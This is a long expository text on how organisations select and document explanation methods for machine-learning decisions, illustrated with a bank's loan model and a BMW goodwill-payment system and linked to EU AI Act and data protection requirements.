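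The meta-analysis is evidence that explanations can be useful, but it doesn't help much in choosing between SHAP and LIME. These methods attach numbers to a model's features, which is quite different from the written reasons generative AI can give for its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. They did not examine whether more faithful explanations led to larger gains.

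### Flaws in the studies

In 2025, twenty researchers met at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to improve how the field tests explanations. Their report, edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly and published in *Explainability in Focus*, says that many studies never involve people and that researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments. One participant had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications, many with overlapping names or meanings.

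Even studies with people often measure something other than what the organisation needs. A review of 73 papers, cited in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), found that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related, but one can't be used to measure another. Studies can also lack the comparison needed to tell whether explanations helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. They never saw the model's output without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

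The Dagstuhl group recommends checking an explanation method's fidelity and stability before any study with people. This is sensible, because an explanation that misdescribes the model can waste participants' time or mislead them. A method that passes these checks is worth testing with people, but the checks don't show that it is useful.

For audits, the group drops the joint performance of people and AI from its criteria and keeps understanding, fidelity, stability and coverage of many cases. Fidelity matters more directly here than in fraud review because an auditor looking for discrimination needs a true account of the model, while a fraud analyst mainly needs to make the right decision about a payment. The group's list for auditors also includes trust in the system. This is a doubtful goal because an audit that finds serious faults ought to reduce trust.

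For decision support, the report outlines an experiment in which nurses choose which patient should get an available intensive care bed. They would first decide alone and then see an AI's ranking, either by itself or with one of two kinds of explanation. The AI would be right 80% of the time, and the researchers would report results separately for its correct and incorrect advice. This would show whether explanations help nurses reject bad advice or just make them more likely to follow any advice. Neither fraud study recorded the analysts' decisions before they saw the score, so nobody knows how often an explanation led them to abandon a correct judgement.

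## How to carry out the analysis for one use case

Tests with recipients take up so much of their time that an organisation can try only a few explanations. Most of the choosing therefore happens earlier, when the organisation finds out what its recipients need and discards methods that can't provide it. A workable order is:

1. Describe the system and the decision it serves.
2. Question each recipient separately.
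3. Ask whether a model readable by design would do.
4. Remove incompatible methods.
5. Compare the remaining methods against each need.
6. Test the best candidates with recipients.
7. Decide, and set a date for review.

The questionnaire that Vermeire and colleagues published with their needs card covers the early steps well but is less helpful once someone has a shortlist. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) object that the method has no technical checks or user tests for the explanations it selects, and they add both in a case at BMW.

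### Asking the questions

The first step is to record which business process the system belongs to, what the model's inputs and outputs are, and what type of model it is. The people who built or run the model usually know these details. At the bank that bought its scoring model, nobody knows the type, so the bank can consider only methods that work with any model. It also helps to ask whether staff can overrule the model, because if they can, they need explanations too.

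Suppose the bank's loan officers can overrule a refusal. An officer and a refused applicant might answer some of the other questions like this:

| Question | Refused applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| General insight or one case? | One case | One case |
| What is the explanation for? | Getting approved next time | Deciding whether to overrule |
| Must suggested changes be realistic? | Yes | Doesn't apply |
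| Can it show other customers' cases? | No | Yes, without names |
| How soon must it arrive? | Within a week | At once |
| How long is there to read it? | Ten minutes | Two minutes |

The first answer rules out global explanations for both people. The applicant's purpose then suggests a counterfactual, found by a search that excludes changes the applicant can't make. Because the letter can take a week, the search can be slow and an employee can check the result.

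The officer has little use for advice on getting approved. A short attribution or similar past applications might help, and the bank can take those applications from its own files without needing the supplier's training data. The shortlists therefore differ even though the model and the decision are the same. If the bank had asked its legal department the privacy question only once, for everyone, it would probably have ruled out past cases for the officer too.

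Some questions are hard for recipients to answer. Few applicants, for example, could say how much approximation they would accept in an explanation. Vermeire and colleagues planned to record which questions people couldn't answer, and they recommend involving the model's developers in the more technical questions. They also cite researchers who avoid discussing explanation methods with recipients. These researchers ask recipients what they are trying to achieve, then write or draw scenarios showing where and when an explanation would help.

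The bank can also show the person a sample explanation and ask what they would do next. If an applicant looks at an attribution and says "so there's no point paying off my debts", the bank learns that people may misread attributions as advice about what to change. If a question still has no answer, the bank should record an assumption and test it later, because a blank would suggest that the recipient has no such need.

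Recipients' needs can also conflict. Many conflicts disappear if each person gets a separate explanation, as with the officer's past cases. But suppose the applicant wants to know exactly how much more income would lead to approval, and the bank's risk team wants to keep the cut-off secret. Separate explanations can't resolve this conflict, because both needs concern the same letter. In the original loan example, the applicant needed another 10,000 euros a year. The bank could write that an extra 12,000 would be enough, which is true, hides the exact cut-off and leaves a small margin if the applicant's circumstances change. It also gives the applicant a target 2,000 euros higher than necessary. Someone responsible for both customers and risk should decide whether that is fair, since it isn't a technical question.

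### Would a readable model do?

One item on the questionnaire is whether an inherently transparent model is an option. It's best to settle this before comparing post-hoc methods, because a transparent model can make many of them unnecessary.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the people who receive them can't tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong.

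Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate. With structured data and meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. And people who can read a model can spot and fix problems in the data, which may improve accuracy more than a complex model would.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If people enter 1% of the factors wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

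Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. One approach is to search for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. Setting λ to 0.01 means giving up as much as one percentage point of accuracy to remove a rule. Finding the best model under this formula is a hard computing problem, although the program behind the three-rule model solved it in under a minute.

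The main argument against readable models is that they sometimes predict less well, and that this loss can matter more than the gain in clarity. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) take this view in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. For instance, they doubt that drivers of automated cars could use an explanation as the car acts. A more powerful model might be justified in that case if investigators can still examine it after an accident.

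Recent comparisons support both sides. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained to identify survey respondents who had had a heart attack. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. The readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, reached 0.843. The best of the others reached 0.844 but took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the readable model. Removing two features that were probably consequences of heart disease lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

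In credit, choosing a readable model may sacrifice more predictive performance. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best performers were opaque models that other developers had already trained on many tables. In one experiment with a default rate of 15%, the best of these had an AUC of 0.783, against 0.716 for logistic regression, a traditional readable model. A more flexible readable model might close part of that gap. However, logistic regression's average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual default rate, while the leading model's was 1.4 points too low.

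A bank would have to make this comparison with its own data, and with more than one readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks such as approving or refusing a loan. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

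Even when a model is readable, it is still necessary to ask recipients what they want. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems in which readable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. The three-term loan formula earlier was easy to read, but the applicant still needed someone to work out which change was feasible. The bank with the bought-in model can't switch to a readable one by itself, but it can ask for one when the contract is due for renewal.

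### From a shortlist to a decision

If the bank keeps the black-box model, it runs the compatibility checks. For each need, it can then record how well each remaining method meets that need and the basis for each judgement. A counterfactual search meets the applicant's need to know how to get approved, but SHAP does not. The bank should measure fidelity and stability on its own model, since scores from elsewhere may not apply to it.

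Two or three candidate methods are enough for a test with people. The test needs a group that gets no explanation, because the fraud analysts did about as well with the score alone as with an explanation. It should also measure whether each explanation meets the need. The bank could show applicants a sample refusal and ask which of four revised applications would succeed. For loan officers, it could record each decision before and after they see the explanation.

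The last step is to choose a method and set a date to review the choice. Some events, such as retraining the model or giving explanations to a new group of people, should prompt an earlier review. Baesens and colleagues warn that models from outside suppliers can change through new weights or software updates, so organisations need a way to detect changes that require revalidation. The bank could rerun the explanations for a fixed set of applications after every update.

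### Goodwill payments at BMW

Haas and colleagues followed a similar procedure for a system that helps BMW handle goodwill requests. BMW funded the study and employed two of the five researchers. In a goodwill request, a dealer asks BMW to contribute to a customer's repair that the warranty doesn't cover and that BMW has no legal duty to pay for. In an earlier study of about 689,000 requests, fixed rules could settle only half, and human assessors had to decide the rest.

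BMW already had a model trained on assessors' past decisions. It recommended what percentage of the labour costs and of the parts costs to pay, each from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. It imitated the assessors well, but BMW didn't use it because nobody could understand how it reached its recommendations. The plan was for assessors to decide first, then look at the model's recommendation and its explanation if the recommendation differed from their decision.

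The project had six phases: identifying recipients, choosing a type of explanation, designing its presentation, building the software, testing it technically and testing it with recipients. The team sorted recipients into assessors, IT specialists and a group of overseers that included managers, auditors and business specialists.

To choose a type of explanation, the team surveyed 36 people in one national market: 16 assessors, 12 IT specialists and 8 overseers. The survey described feature importance, rules, typical past cases and counterfactuals in plain language, with examples, and asked people how far they agreed that each would be useful. The median answer was "agree" for everything except local feature importance (the factors behind one recommendation), for which the median IT specialist and overseer answered "strongly agree".

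The team chose local feature importance for everyone. That was reasonable for the IT specialists and overseers, but the evidence is weak for the assessors, who would use the explanations most and whose median answer was the same for every option. Haas and colleagues suspect that many people hadn't fully understood how the options differed. The survey also showed that some of the team's guesses were wrong. They had expected people to prefer rules, since BMW already used a rule-based system, and overseers to prefer global explanations.

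The team then used SHAP to produce four designs. Two were texts listing the main factors for and against a payment, one of which also compared the recommendation with the amount the dealer had requested. The other two were charts showing how each factor moved the recommendation up or down from the average.

In a second survey, 23 people, including 11 assessors, picked their favourite explanation. The most popular was the text that mentioned the dealer's request, chosen by about half of all respondents and nearly two-thirds of the assessors. The published share is exactly half, which is impossible with 23 people, so one of the figures must be slightly off. Most assessors evidently didn't mind that the text, unlike the charts, doesn't show how large each effect is.

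To test stability, the researchers made tiny changes to 100 requests, such as adding a month to the car's age. They checked how often the recommendation and the most important factors changed.

| What changed | Labour costs | Parts costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1% | 0% |
| Top two factors | 4% | 0% |
| Top three factors | 12% | 18% |
| Top five factors | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues considered this stable enough, mainly because the top two factors rarely changed. However, the text designs include factors above or below certain cut-offs, which seems to allow up to about eight of the 26 features. Two customers with almost identical cars could therefore get noticeably different lists. Showing only two or three factors would have been safer.

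To test fidelity, the team took 578 requests and replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with random values, one after another. The model's error rose sharply after the first replacement and kept rising before levelling off, which suggests that SHAP had found features the model relied on. Replacing features in random order would also raise the error, but the researchers don't report by how much, so it is hard to tell how good the ranking was.

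Each explanation took about 25 seconds, which Haas and colleagues call the average, although their results list it as the maximum. The delay was acceptable because the software computes the explanation in the background when a request arrives, and an assessor usually opens the request later. The same delay would have been too long for the card-payment system described earlier, which allowed only 200 milliseconds.

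The second survey also asked about the system as a whole. The median respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. These are opinions, and nobody measured speed or decision quality. The fraud analysts had also become more confident with real explanations, but their decisions were no better. Haas and colleagues warn about over-reliance.

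BMW would find it difficult to measure whether explanations improve decisions, because a goodwill request has no correct answer. If BMW pays 60% of a repair, it never learns whether the customer would have stayed loyal if it had paid 40%. BMW could check whether assessors treat similar requests more alike after seeing explanations, or include some clearly bad recommendations and see which assessors reject them. Because assessors decide before they see the recommendation, the system could easily record every time they change their minds.

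Two omissions probably affected the choice. The team considered only post-hoc methods, so it never tested whether a readable model could match the black box. It also didn't survey dealers or customers, who the researchers thought would find counterfactuals attractive. If it had surveyed them, BMW might have ended up with two kinds of explanation.

### A table for critical systems

McDermid and colleagues, from the University of York, start from a table that connects recipients with methods. It covers safety-critical systems in general, and their worked example is clinical. These are four of its six columns, with the clinician and patient standing for "expert user" and "prediction recipient":

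| | Regulator | Accident investigator | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Confidence, compliance | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Confidence, control, challenge | Challenge |
| Timing | Before use | After the incident | With the output | With the output |
| To explain the model | Readable models, adversarial examples, influential training cases | Permutation importance, counterfactuals, TreeSHAP | Permutation importance, readable models | None |
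| To explain one output | None | KernelSHAP, counterfactuals | Readable models, counterfactuals | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, readable models |

Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to cause a model to make an error. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, and DeepLIFT is an attribution method for neural networks.

A regulator approving a system needs to understand the whole model before anyone uses it, so an attribution for one patient won't be enough. A clinician needs an explanation specific to the patient at the moment of decision, along with some idea of how the model works in general. These points should hold in most hospitals, so a project team can start from them and skip some basic questions.

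The table doesn't single out one method, as McDermid and colleagues note. The hospital still has to find out whether its model is a neural network, how long a clinician can spend reading an explanation, and which changes a counterfactual may suggest. The entries are also debatable. For example, the patient's column omits counterfactuals, although a patient on a ventilator, or their family, might well ask what has to improve before the patient can come off it.

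Their example concerns that decision. Two neural networks predicted whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Both were right about 87% of the time, but DeepLIFT showed that one gave almost no weight to age or gender and relied more on signs that clinicians use, such as the depth of breaths, while the other gave age and gender more weight. McDermid and colleagues think regulators should see this kind of information, but they caution that ignoring gender doesn't make a model unbiased. They also present the example as support for a clinician's confidence, yet DeepLIFT isn't in the clinician's column of their table, so a hospital that treated the table as a complete list would have missed DeepLIFT.

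### What can be reused

A full analysis takes a lot of work. BMW's analysis required two surveys, several focus groups and a new piece of software, and the team still did not have time to divide the overseers into smaller groups with more similar needs. This effort is easier to justify for a company that receives tens of thousands of requests a year than for one that uses a model once a week.

Much of the preparation needs doing only once. Teams can reuse the method cards and the questionnaire, and can use a table like McDermid and colleagues' as a list of candidates to check. Past cases are useful mostly because they show mistakes to avoid. A team that had read about the BMW case would know to show people realistic examples before asking which type of explanation they prefer, and to check how many factors an explanation can list before the list becomes unstable.

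The answers, the measurements of fidelity and stability, and the results of tests with people carry over less easily. Baesens and colleagues make a similar point about prediction models that many banks share. Someone could study a model's general robustness and known failures once for all the banks, but each bank would still have to validate the model, because its performance depends on that bank's customers, data, definitions and intended use.

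Old answers can still save time. If BMW introduced the system in a second country, it could show the assessors there the first group's answers and ask what was different, instead of starting with a blank form. It could keep the software and the text design, but it would have to repeat the stability test on local requests and try the explanations on some local assessors. For a model that makes a few low-stakes decisions a month, an hour with each kind of recipient and a trial of two sample explanations may be enough.

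## What the record should contain: trade-offs, disadvantages and risks

An organisation will eventually have to defend its choice of method for a use case to an auditor or decide whether to change it, so Vermeire and colleagues recommend documenting the analysis in detail. The expert should show how far the method meets each need and state the method's disadvantages and risks, so that the organisation gets "substantiated and nuanced advice" and not just the name of a method. They published the questionnaire and forms for describing methods and needs, but no form for this record, so each organisation has to design its own.

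Müller and colleagues mention several kinds of standard document in machine learning: datasheets for datasets, model cards for trained models and care labels for the resources a model uses. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets document explanation methods. But even a complete fact sheet for SHAP wouldn't show why a bank gave SHAP to its auditor and something else to its customers.

The fact sheet can save the bank some work, though. Sokol and Flach intended it partly to expose gaps between a method's theoretical qualities and what a particular software package does. If a fact sheet shows that a SHAP package only approximates the values, the bank can link to that entry and then measure how much the approximation matters for its own model.

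### Nine fields

| Field | What to write | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Use case and recipients | The decision, the model version, who gets an explanation | Noticing when a new group starts receiving explanations |
| Needs | Each need in the recipient's words, with a test and pass mark | Checking the result against the original question |
| Methods considered | Each method and the reason for rejecting it | Reopening a rejection when its reason no longer holds |
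| Version and settings | Software, baseline, random seed, features the method may change | Repeating the calculation |
| Result for each need | Met, partly met or unmet, with evidence | Showing what the explanation can't do |
| Trade-offs | What the organisation gained and gave up, in numbers | Letting someone else disagree |
| Risks | What could go wrong, the safeguard and its owner | Making one person responsible for acting |
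| Limits disclosed | The exact wording that recipients see | Checking that the people affected know the limits |
| Review | A date, and events that bring it forward | Catching a choice that has gone out of date |

The record should state each need in the person's own words, so that methods can be tested against it. If an applicant asks "What would get me a yes next time?" and an analyst writes down "actionability", any method described as actionable will appear to meet the need. The analyst should write down the test and its pass mark before trying any method, because it is tempting to lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

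The record should include the reasons for rejecting a method, because they may stop applying. For example, if the supplier's next contract gives the bank access to the training data, the bank can reconsider tracing scores back to influential examples without repeating the whole analysis.

The name "SHAP" alone isn't enough to repeat the calculation, because settings can change an explanation completely, as the choice of baseline did for the refused applicant. The bank should also fix the baseline before it sees any results. Otherwise an employee could try several baselines and keep the one that makes the model look best, without putting any incorrect numbers on the chart.

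The record needs a rule for deciding whether each need is met, partly met or unmet. Under one workable rule, a need is met only if a measurement on the organisation's own model, or a test with recipients, reaches the pass mark. It is partly met if the evidence covers only some cases or rests on judgement, and unmet otherwise. Published ratings, such as the scores in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count as judgement, because a bank that copied them into its record would not have measured anything itself.

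The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's technical specification distinguishes a "rationale", the information on which a system based its decision, from a "justification", information that would have been sufficient for the decision, whether or not it played any part. If a bank's model refuses someone because of low income and an employee writes a letter citing a missed payment, the letter may give a justification but not the rationale. An auditor who wants to know how the model works needs the rationale, so the bank should record in this field which of the two its explanation provides.

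The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. Testing applicants on revised applications, as described earlier, is a simple way to measure it.

The record should give a number for each side of a trade-off wherever possible. A manager can accept or reject a statement like "Naming only the missed payment makes the letter one line long and leaves three of the six points unexplained." If the record says only "We gave up some completeness for simplicity," nobody can check it.

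### What can go wrong

Annex C of the ISO/IEC draft covers concerns and limitations. Its headings are human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and explanation communication. An organisation can use these headings as a checklist and add the risks of gaming and instability, which are not among them. The examples below concern the loan applicant and an auditor at the same bank.

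The entries under cognitive biases are confirmation bias, over-interpretation, "abhor a vacuum" and misinterpretation. An auditor who already believes the model is sound could show confirmation bias by dismissing a strange attribution as noise. An applicant might over-interpret an attribution of −1 for debts by assuming that clearing them could add at most 1. "Abhor a vacuum" could apply to an applicant who hears only about the missed payment and guesses at other reasons, perhaps that the bank dislikes their neighbourhood.

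People can also misinterpret a true sentence. If the bank writes that an extra 12,000 euros of income would be enough, some applicants will think they need all 12,000. A warning in small print is a weak safeguard. It would be better to ask a few applicants what they think the sentence means and rewrite it until most of them understand it correctly.

Persuasion is a problem when an explanation makes people more confident without making them more accurate, as happened with the fraud analysts. The draft has a separate heading for how persuasion interacts with expertise. At the bank, the auditor can rerun the model and catch a misleading explanation, but the applicant can't, so the bank has to check the explanation before it sends the letter.

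An auditor who receives a neat chart for every refusal may still over-rely on the charts and stop querying the model directly. The bank could put a few applications with known faults into each audit sample and record how many the auditor finds.

Explanations can leak information about customers or about the model. Some counterfactual methods show a real past applicant as the nearest approved case, and in a small town a few details might identify that person. Using artificial cases avoids this.

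The model is harder to protect. In the bank's units of 10,000 euros, it approves an application on the boundary when

2 × income − debts − 3 × missed payments = 5

This equation describes a flat plane, and any three points on it that aren't in a straight line are enough to determine it. The refused applicant could reach the boundary with an income of 5, debts of 2 and one missed payment, or with an income of 4, no debts and one missed payment. If the bank's letter gives both routes exactly, it contains two of the points. A letter to a second applicant, with debts of 1 and no missed payments, would give the third point by saying that an income of 3 reaches the boundary. Anyone who sees both letters and guesses that the rule is linear can work out how the bank trades off income, debts and missed payments.

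Adding the same safety margin to every letter shifts the plane and hides the exact cut-off, but still exposes the relative weights. A random margin would hide more, but two identical applicants would then get different targets.

Gaming means changing the inputs without changing what they are supposed to measure. An applicant could move a debt into a relative's name for a month, get the loan and take the debt back. The bank can verify debts independently. It can also check whether people approved after following its advice default more often than other borrowers with the same score. If they do, people may be using the advice to improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers.

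Instability matters to an applicant mainly because advice takes time to follow. Someone may spend a year paying off debts and still be refused a loan because the bank has changed its model. The bank could state how long its figures hold and keep the old version of the model available for checks until then. It can't promise a loan a year ahead, and the applicant should know that before starting.

The headings under explanation communication include display comprehensiveness, ease of use, control mechanisms and information overload. Problems in these areas can undo the other safeguards. Many applicants who read the letter on a phone will never see the sentence about limits if it is on the second screen. Adding a warning for every risk creates another risk, that applicants will stop reading the warnings. The record can list every risk, while the letter mentions only the two or three that could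 change what the applicant does.

### A completed record for the loan

The following invented record covers the refused applicant from the earlier examples. The bank bought its scoring model and can see only the scores, not the formula. The amounts for this applicant follow from the formula, and all other figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Use case | Personal loans; supplier's model, version 4.2; approval at a score of 5 |
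| Recipients | Refused applicants; the bank's internal auditor |
| Methods chosen | Counterfactual search for applicants; SHAP on 2,000 past applications for the auditor |
| Rejected: LIME | The top factor changed in 14% of reruns |
| Rejected: similar past cases | Would show applicants other customers' files |
| Rejected: surrogate tree | Matched the model on 94% of 2,000 applications, but on only 70% of the 300 refusals |
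| Rejected: influential training examples | Supplier withholds the training data |
| Settings | Search may change income and debts only; letters add a margin of 2,000 euros of yearly income; SHAP baseline of 500 past applicants, fixed before the first run |
| Limits told to applicants | "These changes would be enough today. Smaller ones may also be enough. Ask us to check." |
| Limits told to the auditor | SHAP divides up the gap from an average score and doesn't show the effect of changing a factor |
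| Review | In 12 months, or after a model update, a new group of recipients or a contract renewal |

The next part covers the needs, in the recipients' words.

| Recipient | Need | Result | Evidence (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "What would get me a yes next time?" | Met | The model approved all 300 suggested changes; 39 of 50 people picked the right revised application, against 22 of 50 without an explanation (pass mark 35) |
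| Applicant | "What's the least I have to do?" | Partly met | The suggested income is 2,000 euros above the minimum |
| Auditor | "Which factors drive refusals?" | Partly met | Same ranking in 20 of 20 reruns, but nobody has checked it on a retrained model |
| Auditor | "Did the model learn from unfair past decisions?" | Unmet | Neither method can show this without the training data |

The main trade-off is the safety margin. Asking for 2,000 euros more income than necessary hides the exact cut-off and protects the applicant if their income later falls by that much.

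With the same margin, the other route becomes "clear your debts and earn 2,000 euros more", even though clearing the debts alone would be enough. An applicant who could pay off the debts but had no chance of a raise might therefore give up for no reason. The bank could easily miss this serious disadvantage if its record contained only "added a safety margin". The offer to check smaller changes is meant to help, but some people won't take it up. The bank could reasonably drop the margin for debts and keep it for income.

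| Risk | Safeguard (illustrative) | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants take the suggested change for the minimum | Test the wording with 20 people; check smaller changes free of charge | Head of lending |
| Repeated checks reveal the cut-off | Three checks per applicant | Fraud team |
| Letters reveal the relative weights | None; the bank accepts this risk | Head of risk |
| Applicants hide debts | Verify debts with a credit agency | Fraud team |
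| A supplier's update makes old letters wrong | Rerun 50 fixed applications after every update | Model risk team |
| The auditor treats SHAP as showing the effect of a change | Run the model directly to answer such questions | Head of audit |

Checks are limited because the applicant learns from each one whether a particular income would succeed, and can use that to halve the range in which the cut-off lies. Seven checks would narrow a range of 10,000 euros to less than 100, while three would narrow it only to 1,250.

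Each owner needs the power to act. The analyst who runs the counterfactual search will probably notice first that letters are wrong, but only the head of lending can stop them from going out.

Recording the auditor's last need as unmet keeps the auditor from mistaking the SHAP ranking for an answer to it. In the meantime, the bank can compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, which would show some unfair patterns but not their causes. Recording the need also gives the bank a specific request to make when it renews the contract.

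### What the EU AI Act expects

The AI Act gives different duties to a system's provider (usually the company that developed it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it). The bank that bought its model is a deployer.

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV says this documentation must include the system's general logic, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. Article 13 requires instructions that help deployers interpret the system's outputs and understand its limits.

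These provisions overlap with the fields for settings, trade-offs and limits. But the provider writes the documents for regulators and deployers, and they don't have to show whether a refused applicant's question was answered. The bank can therefore attach them to its record but can't use them as a substitute for it.

Under amendments passed in July 2026, small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a company takes over the role of provider, for instance by substantially modifying a system it bought, the amendments also require the original supplier to pass on its documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified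 that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. That provision doesn't give an ordinary deployer these rights, so the bank should negotiate for similar information in its contract.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main high-risk rules, including Articles 11 and 13, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision. It appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it isn't in the part that was postponed. However, it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk has been postponed. It is therefore unclear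 whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. Until a court or regulator settles this, a bank would be wise to act as if the applicant can.

The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A bank could buy an unchanged model in 2028 and still benefit from the exemption if the supplier had sold the same model before the start date. Recording the model version and its updates gives the bank evidence about when the exemption ends.

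There is also little official guidance on what good documentation looks like. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The ISO/IEC specification isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give companies that presumption.

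### Courts, data protection and financial supervisors

Data protection law in the EU already gives people a right to information about automated decisions, so a bank there can't wait for these questions to be resolved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

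The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court didn't require any particular method.

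Under the ruling, a company also can't withhold the information simply by claiming trade secrets. It has to submit the disputed material to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A bank that leaves its cut-off out of a letter should therefore record what it withheld and why.

The right covers automated decisions, and it may apply even if a bank argues that its loan officers make the final choice. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

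In 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance that isn't legally binding. It distinguishes six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data went into it, how the organisation made it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects it may have. Organisations choose which to prioritise by considering the sector, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience.

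SHAP or a counterfactual search mainly helps with the first type. An applicant who wants to know whom to ask for a human review needs a name and a phone number. A record limited to explanation methods could leave out such a need, so the bank should list it and note that another part of the organisation has to meet it.

Financial supervisors tend to start from rules on model risk, which require banks to understand and control the models they use. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, discusses these rules in *Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. The paper points out that complex AI models can be hard to fit into rules written for simpler models, and that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided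 the bank assesses and manages the risks properly.

To use this flexibility, a bank would have to show how much performance it gained, what it could no longer explain and what it did to compensate. A record with measured trade-offs, unmet needs and named owners would supply much of that evidence, but a supervisor would also want to know whether the safeguards work.

### Do records change choices?

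People may fill in the record only to justify a method they have already chosen. A busy team that already wants to use SHAP can describe a need that SHAP meets, list two implausible alternatives and write "low" beside every risk. The record then makes the choice look careful without having changed the explanation. In some of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, explanations themselves had become a formality, and there is no reason to expect records to be different.

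Vermeire and colleagues expect documentation to encourage a thorough analysis, but they haven't tested this. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of document.

In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Boyd gave 23 engineers a machine learning task with a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud. Eleven also received a datasheet, which they used, and they raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. The sample is small, and noticing a problem is easier than changing a product because of it. Still, the experiment suggests that documents can affect how people work when people receive them before making a decision. Somebody else had written the datasheet, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether filling in a form makes its author more careful.

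*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Authors filled in the training section most consistently. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those they most often left out. This supports the objection, because the sections that describe weaknesses are apparently the easiest to skip, even though they are the most useful to someone choosing a model.

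The same team added detailed cards to 42 popular models that lacked them, and downloads rose moderately. Documentation may therefore influence which model people pick. But more downloads don't show that people chose more suitable models, and a persuasive document could raise downloads as much as an accurate one.

Some simple rules would make an empty record harder to produce. The organisation can require teams to write down the needs and pass marks before anyone runs a method, and keep the dated version. It can ask someone who didn't choose the method to repeat one measurement and call one recipient. It can also look more closely at any record that lists no unmet needs, since needs conflict and methods are limited, but teams will learn to get around this rule by including one harmless unmet need.

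The record should also be no longer than necessary. The amended AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment for some high-risk systems, but lets deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. A bank can likewise link to its existing risk register. For a model that makes a few minor decisions a month, one page would be enough to cover what people need explained, the method and its settings, the results, the biggest risk and a review date.

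Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether keeping a record makes a difference. They could give several teams the same use case, ask half of them to complete a record as they worked, and compare the methods the teams chose and how well recipients could use the explanations. If both halves chose the same methods, the record might still help auditors trace a decision, but organisations would have less reason to spend time on it before choosing a method.
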